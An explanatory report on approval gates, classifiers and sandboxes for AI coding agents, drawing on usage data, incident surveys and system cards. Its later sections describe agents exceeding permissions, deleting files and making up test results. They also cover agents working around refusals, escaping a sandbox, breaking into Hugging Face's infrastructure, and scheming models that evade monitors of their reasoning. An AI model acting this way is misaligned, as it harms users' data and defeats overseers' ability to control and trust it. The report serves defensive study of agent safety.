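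Where the hold happens could also matter. GASA's *APP Scams and Fraud*, an opinion article from an anti-scam group, favors letting the receiving bank hold suspicious money, which it must now normally pass on within two hours. The receiving bank may know something that the sender's bank doesn't, such as that the recipient's account is new. Likewise, the owner of a shared server may be better placed to judge an agent's deletion than the user who asked for it.

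Developers of agents could copy the trigger for a safeguard that banks in Singapore use against scams. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Banks launch enhanced safeguards to better protect accounts from scammers* explains that the safeguard applies to accounts holding at least S$50,000 and starts when a payment would bring the total withdrawn within 24 hours to more than half of the balance. Because the limit counts the total, splitting a large transfer into small ones doesn't avoid it. A similar limit could pause an agent that deletes customer records one at a time. Like the banks' rule, it would sometimes delay legitimate work.

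### When a preview differs from the real run

A preview is only useful if the real action does the same thing. With YoloFS, the preview shows changes that have already happened in the copy, and committing them moves those same files into place. This is more reliable than a trial run followed by a real one, which may download a newer package, get a different answer from a website or behave differently because the date has changed. A malicious program might also detect the trial and do nothing harmful until it is over.

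Some tools have a "dry run" option that lists what they would do. The list is the tool's own prediction, so it can be wrong if the tool has a bug. It may also leave out indirect effects, such as an automatic email sent whenever a customer's record changes.

Even an accurate preview can become out of date. Lyu and colleagues describe two agents working on the same cluster. One copied the settings of a service to test a new release, while the other was repairing a fault in those settings. The repair worked, but the copy still contained the fault, and both agents reported success. A person who had approved the copy a few seconds earlier would have approved settings that were no longer correct.

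Approval should therefore apply to one exact action in one exact situation. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, shows how a developer can do this. Suppose an agent wants to publish a make-up quiz for one student:

1. The agent prepares a full description of the action, including the student, the opening and closing times, and a fingerprint of the questions. It also lists conditions that must still be true, such as that the quiz is unpublished.
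2. The program calculates a digest of this description, which is a short code that changes if any detail changes.
3. A person approves that digest. The approval works once and expires after 15 minutes.
4. Just before publishing, the program checks the digest and the conditions again. If anything differs, it stops and prepares a new request.
5. Afterwards, it records what actually happened by checking the course website, and doesn't rely on the agent's own report.

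Cordon similarly ties each approval to one action, one destination and a limited time. This prevents an agent from getting approval for a harmless email and then changing the recipient.

The digest protects only what the description includes. For a command like "python3 setup.py", the description would need to include the contents of the script and any other files it uses. If the script downloads something while it runs, the developer has to choose an exact version beforehand or block the download.

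An approval to delete an old branch should remain valid only while that branch still ends with the commit the user saw. If a colleague adds work after the preview, the deletion stops, and the user gets a new request that shows the colleague's commit. If changes to any other branch also invalidated the approval, a busy team might never manage to delete the old one, and people would get used to approving the same request again and again.

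## Usage records and the cost in time

Product logs cover far more people than any experiment, and those people have real files and deadlines at stake. But a log usually records only what someone clicked, and nobody has checked whether the click was right.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of single permission requests and suggested that many click through by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate doesn't establish it. If one request in a hundred deserved a refusal, a person who judged every request perfectly would approve 99%, while someone who refused 3% at random without reading any would approve 97%.

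OpenAI's Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it receives, which is more than Anthropic's users do, yet it refused 90% of the synthetic overreach cases in OpenAI's tests. Judging how attentive a reviewer is requires knowing which requests were dangerous, so the experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of inattention than logs from a much larger number of users.

The approval rate has risen since March, when Anthropic described auto mode and the rate was 93%. This may be because users became less careful or because newer models proposed fewer bad actions. The group of users answering these requests may also have changed, since anyone who switched to auto mode after March no longer answers most of them.

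The 39% rejection rate for plans isn't clear evidence of closer reading either, because rejecting a plan is different from refusing a command. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the "no" option for a plan lets the user keep planning and say what to change. A developer who prefers a different design would choose that option, perhaps several times before approving the final version, so the 39% probably includes a lot of ordinary editing.

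### Rules that keep requests out of the queue

Approval rates also leave out every action that never produced a request. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that pre-approves some shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as "allow everything that starts with python". If these are shares of all users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule let the agent do nearly anything.

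Many users also turn the checks off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. If dangerous actions were equally common in all sessions, an approval queue would miss about a quarter of them, even if people judged perfectly in the sessions that started with checks on.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority allowed all commands beginning with "python". One person had pre-approved a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its approvals and sandbox turned off.

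OpenAI writes in an article about its code-review agent that people bypass checks that are slow, noisy or cumbersome. A slow gate can therefore end up checking fewer actions, even if its decisions are accurate.

### How supervision changes with experience

The most detailed usage study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions in late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Over roughly the same range, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from about 5% to 9%. (A turn is everything the agent does between one message from the user and the point where it stops.)

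Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the two groups differ in other ways. The figures cover people who signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged at least five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more corrections.

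Interrupting an agent is a weak substitute for checking its actions before they take effect. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and a command can delete a folder in well under a second. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the published reasons was about stopping a harmful action, though the list isn't complete.

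A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each message from the user set off around 10 actions on average, and sometimes over 100. If users interrupt 9% of turns, they interrupt roughly once every 110 actions. Messages from people with more expertise in the task set off about 12 actions each, compared with 5 for novices, so the users best able to spot a mistake had more actions to watch.

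The agent can also stop itself. In the February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. This safeguard may have weakened since then, because auto mode now encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions.

### How many actions are irreversible

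Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, the service that other companies use to build their own agents. It estimates that 0.8% of the calls, or one in 125, took an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer.

This is far below what the available tools would suggest, since Waghmare and Sufi labelled 115 of 536 tools (21%) as irreversible. The figures differ partly because they labelled whole tools rather than individual calls. Agents also spend most of their time reading and editing files, and the sample counts every such call. A coding agent that edits a file 200 times contributes 200 calls, while an agent that sends one wrong invoice contributes only a few.

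Claude made these classifications from the context of each call, and Anthropic couldn't see what happened afterwards. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests with no real victim. By the same method, Claude found some human involvement in 73% of calls. That figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

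If only about 0.8% of actions are irreversible, an approval queue could hold just those, and a person could examine 80 actions in 10,000 far more carefully than several hundred routine requests. But the system would have to recognise those 80 in advance, and a command like "make clean" doesn't show what it will do.

### What practitioners say they do

Logs can't show why people approve requests. To find out, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

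| How people say they handle requests | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the named file | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

These answers overlap, because the same person may read one request and skim the next. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. One third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. Another had three hours to deliver some work and planned to test the result without reading anything.

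About 62% of respondents also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never allow it administrator rights. These limits are hard to reconcile with the rules in Claude Code users' settings, because a pre-approved Python script can read any password file that the user can. The respondents and the Claude Code users are different people, so this doesn't show that anyone broke their own rule. But many people who allow "python" are probably thinking of the scripts they normally run, not of everything a script could do.

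People probably sound more careful in self-reports than they are. In the survey, 73% claimed to fully understand what their agents do, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described partial understanding or none. The respondents were also volunteers, recruited through professional contacts and social media, and may have had stronger opinions about permissions than most users.

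Salerno and colleagues conclude that systems that learn from past decisions shouldn't assume that someone who has clicked "allow" fifty times wants the fifty-first request approved automatically. That person may have been tired or in a hurry.

### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

To show how Auto-review works in its own offices, OpenAI published an illustrative set of 10,000 actions. Trębacz and colleagues describe what happened to them:

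| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent continued in a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

The user received 3 requests with Auto-review, compared with the 720 they would have received with manual approval. This is in line with OpenAI's statement that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often. The sandbox removed more decisions than Auto-review did, sparing both the user and the reviewer 9,280.

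The comparison assumes that a user in manual mode would answer all 720 requests. Someone who had pre-approved Python scripts would have answered fewer, so Auto-review would have saved them less time. The figures also don't measure safety. Some of the 713 approved actions may have been harmful, and some of the 7 refusals may have been mistakes. Nobody reviewed the other 9,280 actions, which would include any harmful ones inside the sandbox.

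### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has tried to compare actual harm under manual approval and auto mode. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on Anthropic's severity scale, as deleting production data would. The rate was also lower with auto mode at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

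This is the only published comparison of its kind, and the gap is large, but it does not show that auto mode cuts serious harm by 60%.

The biggest problem is that the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1% of the manual ones and 3% of the auto mode ones. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall despite its lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind of session, so either kind could have the higher overall rate of serious harm.

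Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. Sessions with manual approval may therefore have contained more serious harm simply because more of them gave the agent access to production systems, where it could do things like delete a database.

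"Manual approval" may not mean that a person saw the harmful action. About half of command-line users had rules that pre-approved shell commands. If some of the harmful commands ran under those rules, the comparison partly measures the effect of bad rules rather than people's judgement. That effect is still relevant to anyone choosing a default, because real users write such rules.

One bias probably makes auto mode look more harmful than it is. Its sessions run longer without a pause, so each may contain more actions and more chances to do harm. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by randomly assigning new users to one mode or the other and counting harm across all their sessions.

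### Waiting for a person and waiting for a model

The delay from an approval request depends mostly on whether anyone is there to answer it. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who had nothing else to do took a median of 16 to 39 seconds per decision. A developer working in another window may take several minutes to notice the request, and by the queue formula the wait is longer if one person supervises many agents. At Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, an engineer started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m. With manual approval, a single request at 10:05 could have stopped the agent for the rest of the night.

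Automated checks are much faster, but their speed varies widely. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) tested a gate that applies fixed rules first and sends some of the remaining calls to a small model. *StepGuard* (2026) and *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) use models trained to judge each step, and *SAFETY SENTRY* also writes a reason and, where necessary, a question for the user. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) calls a general-purpose model when its fixed checks are inconclusive. The system in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) gives the agent feedback and lets it plan again.

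| Gate | Kind of check | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Sidik and Rokach | Fixed rules | 0.1 milliseconds per call |
| *StepGuard* | Trained model | 0.6 seconds per call |
| Sidik and Rokach | Small trained model | About 0.8 seconds per call |
| *Agent-Sentry* | General-purpose model | 1.2 seconds per call |
| *SAFETY SENTRY* | Trained model that explains its decision | 1.6 seconds per step |
| *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* | Model check plus any new planning | 5.1 seconds per step on average, 24 at most |

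The researchers used different hardware, so small differences in the table mean little, but models do take much longer than rules. Sidik and Rokach's model took about 8,000 times as long as their rules, and the average across 2,070 calls was 0.34 seconds. In a commercial product described in *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), gate checks without a model took about 1 to 6 milliseconds, less than 0.2% of the total time.

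The time a gate adds depends on how often it calls a model as much as on how long each call takes. *Agent-Sentry* used its model for only 3.1% of decisions and added an average of 0.07 seconds to a run, compared with 2.4 seconds if it had used the model for every decision. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks system calls, which are a running program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file. This can catch harm that isn't visible in the original command, but one command can trigger many system calls. The gate called its model 7.8 times per coding task and lengthened the average task from 60 to 108 seconds. An earlier system that made 64 model calls per task added 356% to the time.

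The delay from checking robots' actions varies similarly. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), fixed rules added almost no time, while a gate that reasoned about every small movement added 23 seconds to each task. That delay could be a serious problem for a robot that has to react to people around it.

Anthropic says that a separate classifier call adds a round trip to the server before the action runs, but doesn't give a figure in seconds. As a rough illustration, if 10 of a session's actions needed review, a model that took 1.2 seconds for each would add 12 seconds. A person who was watching the screen and took 16 seconds for each would add nearly three minutes. For most coding work, then, the delay from a classifier is small compared with the delay from the human review it replaces, though it is still slower than running no checks at all.

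### Extra tokens and blocked work

Model checks also use tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually charge. *AgentBouncer* raised the cost of a coding task by 38%, but that was only about $3.60 per thousand tasks. The percentage matters more for a company whose agents run all day on an expensive model. In August, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on most plans for auto mode's classifier. On enterprise and API accounts, separate classifier calls still count towards usage.

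Blocking legitimate work can waste much more time than the check itself takes. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compared three gates on the same assistant. Two versions of a model check blocked 8.2% and 4.3% of harmless cases, and a gate with fixed rules blocked none. But the fixed rules blocked only 3 of the 232 actions they checked, compared with 51 of 264 and 21 of 244 for the model checks, so few false alarms would be expected from them.

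Fixed rules can also be fast because they are crude. Sidik and Rokach's rules blocked all 70 shell commands in a test of 500 tasks, within a tenth of a millisecond each. Blocking them all suits an agent that summarises documents, but a coding agent could hardly work without shell commands. Their small model blocked about 22 harmless file writes, an error they attribute to unbalanced training examples.

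The delay from a false alarm depends on what the agent does next. Anthropic says that a false alarm usually results in a single retry. At OpenAI, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals. In the other cases, the delay can be long if the agent stops to ask and the user has gone home.

According to Vorwerck, auto mode refused at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May. False alarms alone could produce a figure that high. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of 10 actions each. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions, as in Anthropic's launch test, about 15% of sessions would contain at least one false alarm. The article treats the 10% figure as evidence that the classifier is useful without being disruptive. Gusto's engineers may be right that the refusals they saw made sense, but someone would have to review a sample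 to know.

### Longer runs and more code

Vorwerck reports that Claude works "9x longer between interruptions" in auto mode than under the previous default. This company figure doesn't show whether the extra work is any good, and an agent will pause less often if the product stops asking for approval. The factor is much smaller than OpenAI's 200, perhaps because Anthropic compared real sessions, in which many users had already pre-approved commands, while OpenAI's illustration counts every request that could have interrupted someone.

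Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, but this doesn't show that auto mode is the cause. Fewer interruptions could help people produce more, but developers who already write a lot of code have the most to gain from auto mode and are probably the most likely to turn it on. Experience could also explain part of the difference. The February study found that experienced users approve fewer actions by hand, and they may also produce more code.

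The number of code changes is also a poor measure of useful output. Someone still has to review them, so some of the time saved on approvals may become extra work for colleagues. Agents can also split the same work into more changes. To find out whether auto mode is worth using, a company could first turn it on for randomly chosen teams, then compare them with the remaining teams on how many changes passed review and how many later had to be reversed.

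## Incident reports and how agents respond to refusals

Public complaints describe what an agent broke, often in detail, while usage records of clicks and sessions rarely do. But the complaints come mostly from people who noticed the damage and chose to write about it.

### What went wrong in 290 public reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where users file bug reports. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

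In 158 reports, an agent had caused confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had caused damage. Across the 207 incidents and attacks, agents most often overwrote files (44%) or deleted them (39%), and 17% of cases involved leaked secrets. In 42% of the 207, the harm reached beyond the project folder, where version control usually can't restore anything.

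Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable. The user lost everything affected in 23% of cases and part of it, such as work not yet committed to Git, in 17%. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix.

The agents did little to help people discover the damage. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it acknowledged the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, for example by making up test results. Checking the files is therefore more reliable than asking the agent whether everything went well.

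The researchers also looked for causes, and many reports had more than one:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| **Model (any cause)** | **168** |
| Action didn't match what the user wanted | 130 |
| Model didn't follow an explicit instruction | 56 |
| Prompt injection | 21 |
| **Harness (any cause)** | **218** |
| Guardrail failed | 147 |
| Fixed policy didn't suit the task | 130 |
| **User review (any cause)** | **105** |
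| Actions ran on automatic approval | 80 |
| Approval request didn't show the effect | 31 |

The guardrail failures were often due to gaps in coverage. In 77 reports, the protection applied to the agent's built-in tools but not to the shell commands it could also run. In another 52, a filter checked the text of a command but not its effect.

Policies caused trouble by being too loose or too strict. One user of Cursor, a coding tool, turned off its deletion protection so the agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

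In 80 of the 105 reports counted under user review, the user had let actions run without prompts, so nobody reviewed them. These reports are evidence that people turn approval off, which the usage records also show, but they provide almost no evidence of how well people judge the requests they do read.

In half of the 56 cases of unfollowed instructions, the harness had removed the instruction when it shortened the conversation. A better model wouldn't fix that, because it can't follow an instruction it no longer receives.

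### What complaints can show about frequency

The 158 confirmed incidents average about six a month, among products with millions of users. The true number must be higher, since most people who lose a file don't write a public bug report, but the survey offers no way to estimate how much higher. It also doesn't count sessions where nothing went wrong, so it can't be used to calculate the risk per session.

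For the same reason, the survey can't be used to rank products. It includes 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex, but Claude Code may have had more users in that period, or users who were more likely to complain on GitHub.

The share of unrecoverable cases is probably higher in these reports than among all accidents, because people have more reason to publicly report losing years of family documents than losing a file they restored in a minute.

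Leaks can go unreported because the victim may never find out. The survey's cases of users who remained unaware came from security researchers. The real ratio of wrong actions to prompt injections could therefore be quite different from the six to one found in the reports.

The reports also cover only files and end before most users had a classifier by default. The mix of accidents may be different today, especially for agents that send email or handle payments.

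Complaints are much better evidence that a kind of failure can happen than of how often it does. In one report, a command with faulty quotation marks wiped an entire drive. A developer can justify a fixed rule against this without knowing how often it happens.

### Three actions that a classifier stopped

People rarely complain about near misses, since nobody has lost anything. Anthropic describes three near misses from its staff's use of Claude Code, and auto mode blocked all three.

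One incident was the attempt, described earlier, to publish a report on a public site. In another, during a long session, the agent tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods, the small units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

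Anthropic reports that Claude then either found a safer way or checked with the user. Anthropic selected these individual cases for an announcement promoting its feature and gave no count of similar actions that the classifier missed. They show that the classifier can stop serious overreach in real work, but not how reliably.

Anthropic's classifier is best suited to cases like the billing one, where comparing the user's request with the role the agent had chosen was enough to reveal the mismatch. The shutdown was harder to judge, since an administrator might want to stop two thousand pods. Even so, blocking a legitimate shutdown would only have meant asking the user one question, while allowing a mistaken one could have destroyed days of other people's work.

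### Why a blocked agent keeps trying

The public upload began when an ordinary technical failure kept the agent from using the internal drive, so it looked for somewhere else to put the report. In a similar case from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment failed a preliminary safety check and the agent tried to deploy anyway.

People usually want agents to be persistent. If a program is missing, a good agent installs it or uses another one. But the same habit can lead the agent to treat a gate's refusal as another obstacle to work around. This is partly why Trębacz and colleagues favour a separate reviewer.

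Training can strengthen this habit by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, describes a test in which a login page blocked the task and the prompt contained no login details. All the Claude models tested tried to guess the details in every run. Some training tasks had rewarded such guesses, and the behaviour carried over to tasks that hadn't. Anthropic concluded that about half of its computer-use training environments rewarded cheating or left room for it, and has removed them from future training until it can improve them.

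The 100% figure suggests that an agent may not recognise a barrier as a limit on its authority unless someone tells it so. It doesn't mean that models ignore every refusal, because a login page, unlike a gate's refusal, includes no explanation that the action is forbidden and no safer route.

More capable models may also persist longer. OpenAI describes an internal case in which a model spent an hour finding a way past its sandbox to submit a code change to a public repository. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. So a weak boundary that stopped an earlier model may fail to stop its successor, even if the new model is no more hostile.

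The most serious cases come from tests of hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, including attempts to create fake online identities and add malicious code to an open-source project. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

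Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards in its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. It trained its next model, Astra, to respect safety restrictions and added monitoring that can stop activity that looks unauthorised. Cyber tests are a poor guide to how often such incidents happen in office work, but they show what an agent with the right skills can attempt when checks are weaker.

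### Alternatives, repeats and workarounds

An agent can continue after a refusal in three different ways. Suppose a gate has refused to give an agent the administrator role in the billing case. The agent could request a role that can only read bills, which is a permitted alternative. It could request the administrator role again. Or it could look for another way to get the same powers, which would defeat the purpose of the refusal.

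An agent can have a good reason to repeat a refused request. The gate may have refused because it lacked a fact that the agent now supplies, such as the full path of a folder, or the user may have approved the action since. But if nothing has changed, repeating the request only gives the gate another chance to approve it by mistake.

Telling an alternative from a workaround is harder, because both can involve a new command. The gate has to compare what the new action would achieve with what the refused action would have achieved, which a rule that blocks one particular command can't do.

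Trębacz and colleagues report that within OpenAI, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals. This is the best published evidence that a refusal often redirects an agent without ending its work.

However, they don't explain who decided that a solution was acceptable. If a solution counted as acceptable whenever the reviewer approved the agent's next attempt, some could be workarounds that the reviewer failed to recognise. The finding also doesn't show what happened in the remaining cases. Cases where the agent stopped to ask the user, which would be fine, should be counted separately from cases where it tried to get the forbidden result another way.

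OpenAI ends an agent's turn after repeated refusals so that the agent is less likely to game the reviewer. Each refusal comes with a reason, which the agent could use to reword its request so that the same action sounds harmless. A limit on refusals restricts how much the agent can learn this way. Anthropic's version hands control to the user, if one is present. The user may know at once whether the agent or the gate has misunderstood the task.

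### How often models get round restrictions

System cards, the reports that companies publish about new models, contain some relevant measurements.

- Anthropic found Claude Fable 5.1 getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored inside the company.
- For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported occasional attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and also gave a figure below 0.01%.
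- In Anthropic's automated tests, Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass the need for human approval, but less willing than Mythos 5.
- OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

None of these figures measures the share of refusals that a model respects. The 0.01% figure is a share of all monitored responses, and in most of them the agent presumably met no restriction. If one response in 250 met a refusal, 0.01% of all responses would equal 2.5% of refusals. The real share could be higher or lower, because Anthropic doesn't report the number of refusals. The monitor also counts only the cases it detects.

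Anthropic's examples are more informative than the rate. In some, the model overstated what the user had authorised. Others began when a malfunctioning security check blocked legitimate work or when the classifier went down. Auto mode stopped three of the attempts Anthropic describes. All of them appeared to be aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at a goal of the model's own.

When a gate malfunctions, refusing every action is the safe choice, but it leaves the agent with a series of refusals that make no sense. Telling the agent clearly that the gate is out of order and to wait might make it less likely to try to get round the gate, though Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

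A company's own tests can also miss incidents. An outside partner found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox in one of thousands of trials. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, partly because the model hadn't tried to hide what it did, but acknowledged that its own evaluations had missed it. The partner then found that the earlier Fable 5 had done the same thing, and fixed the fault in the sandbox.

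Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic judged that awareness of being in a test had shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures don't show whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse. If it behaved better, a low rate of bypassing approval in tests would understate the rate in ordinary use.

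### A model that hides its aims

The agents in these cases mostly made little effort to hide what they were doing. A gate is much less effective against what researchers call scheming, where a model pursues a goal of its own and hides it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check.

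Anthropic makes a more hopeful point about its own classifier, which judges the agent's actions without reading its reasoning. A model that conceals its reasoning can still be caught if its action breaks a rule. A second kind of monitor can read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and may find a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action. The two checks therefore catch different failures:

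| | Reasoning reveals the aim | Reasoning hides the aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Action breaks a rule** | Either check could catch it | The action check could catch it |
| **Action looks harmless** | The reasoning monitor could catch it | Both checks would probably miss it |

This addresses part of OpenAI's warning, but not the case in the bottom right. That case matters more if models can control what they write in their reasoning, and recent models seem to be getting better at this. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors of their reasoning, mostly in tests where they were told to. The risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning more reliably than most earlier Claude models. In some tests, it was also the best of the models compared at completing a secret side task without detection. Anthropic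 treats the results as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

A model that can hide an aim does not necessarily have one to hide. Anthropic's monitoring of Fable 5.1 found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running strategic deception. That is reassuring about clumsy attempts, but such monitoring would be most likely to miss a model that was good at deception.

OpenAI argues that monitoring single actions is no longer enough for agents that run for hours or days, and that a monitor should review the whole course of the work. This could reveal a harmful plan made up of harmless-looking steps. But a monitor may detect the plan only after some steps have taken effect, so it works best alongside staging or a hold period, which keep those steps reversible for longer.

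Hard limits work whatever the model's aim is, but only if the agent can't find a gap in them, as OpenAI's sandbox case shows.
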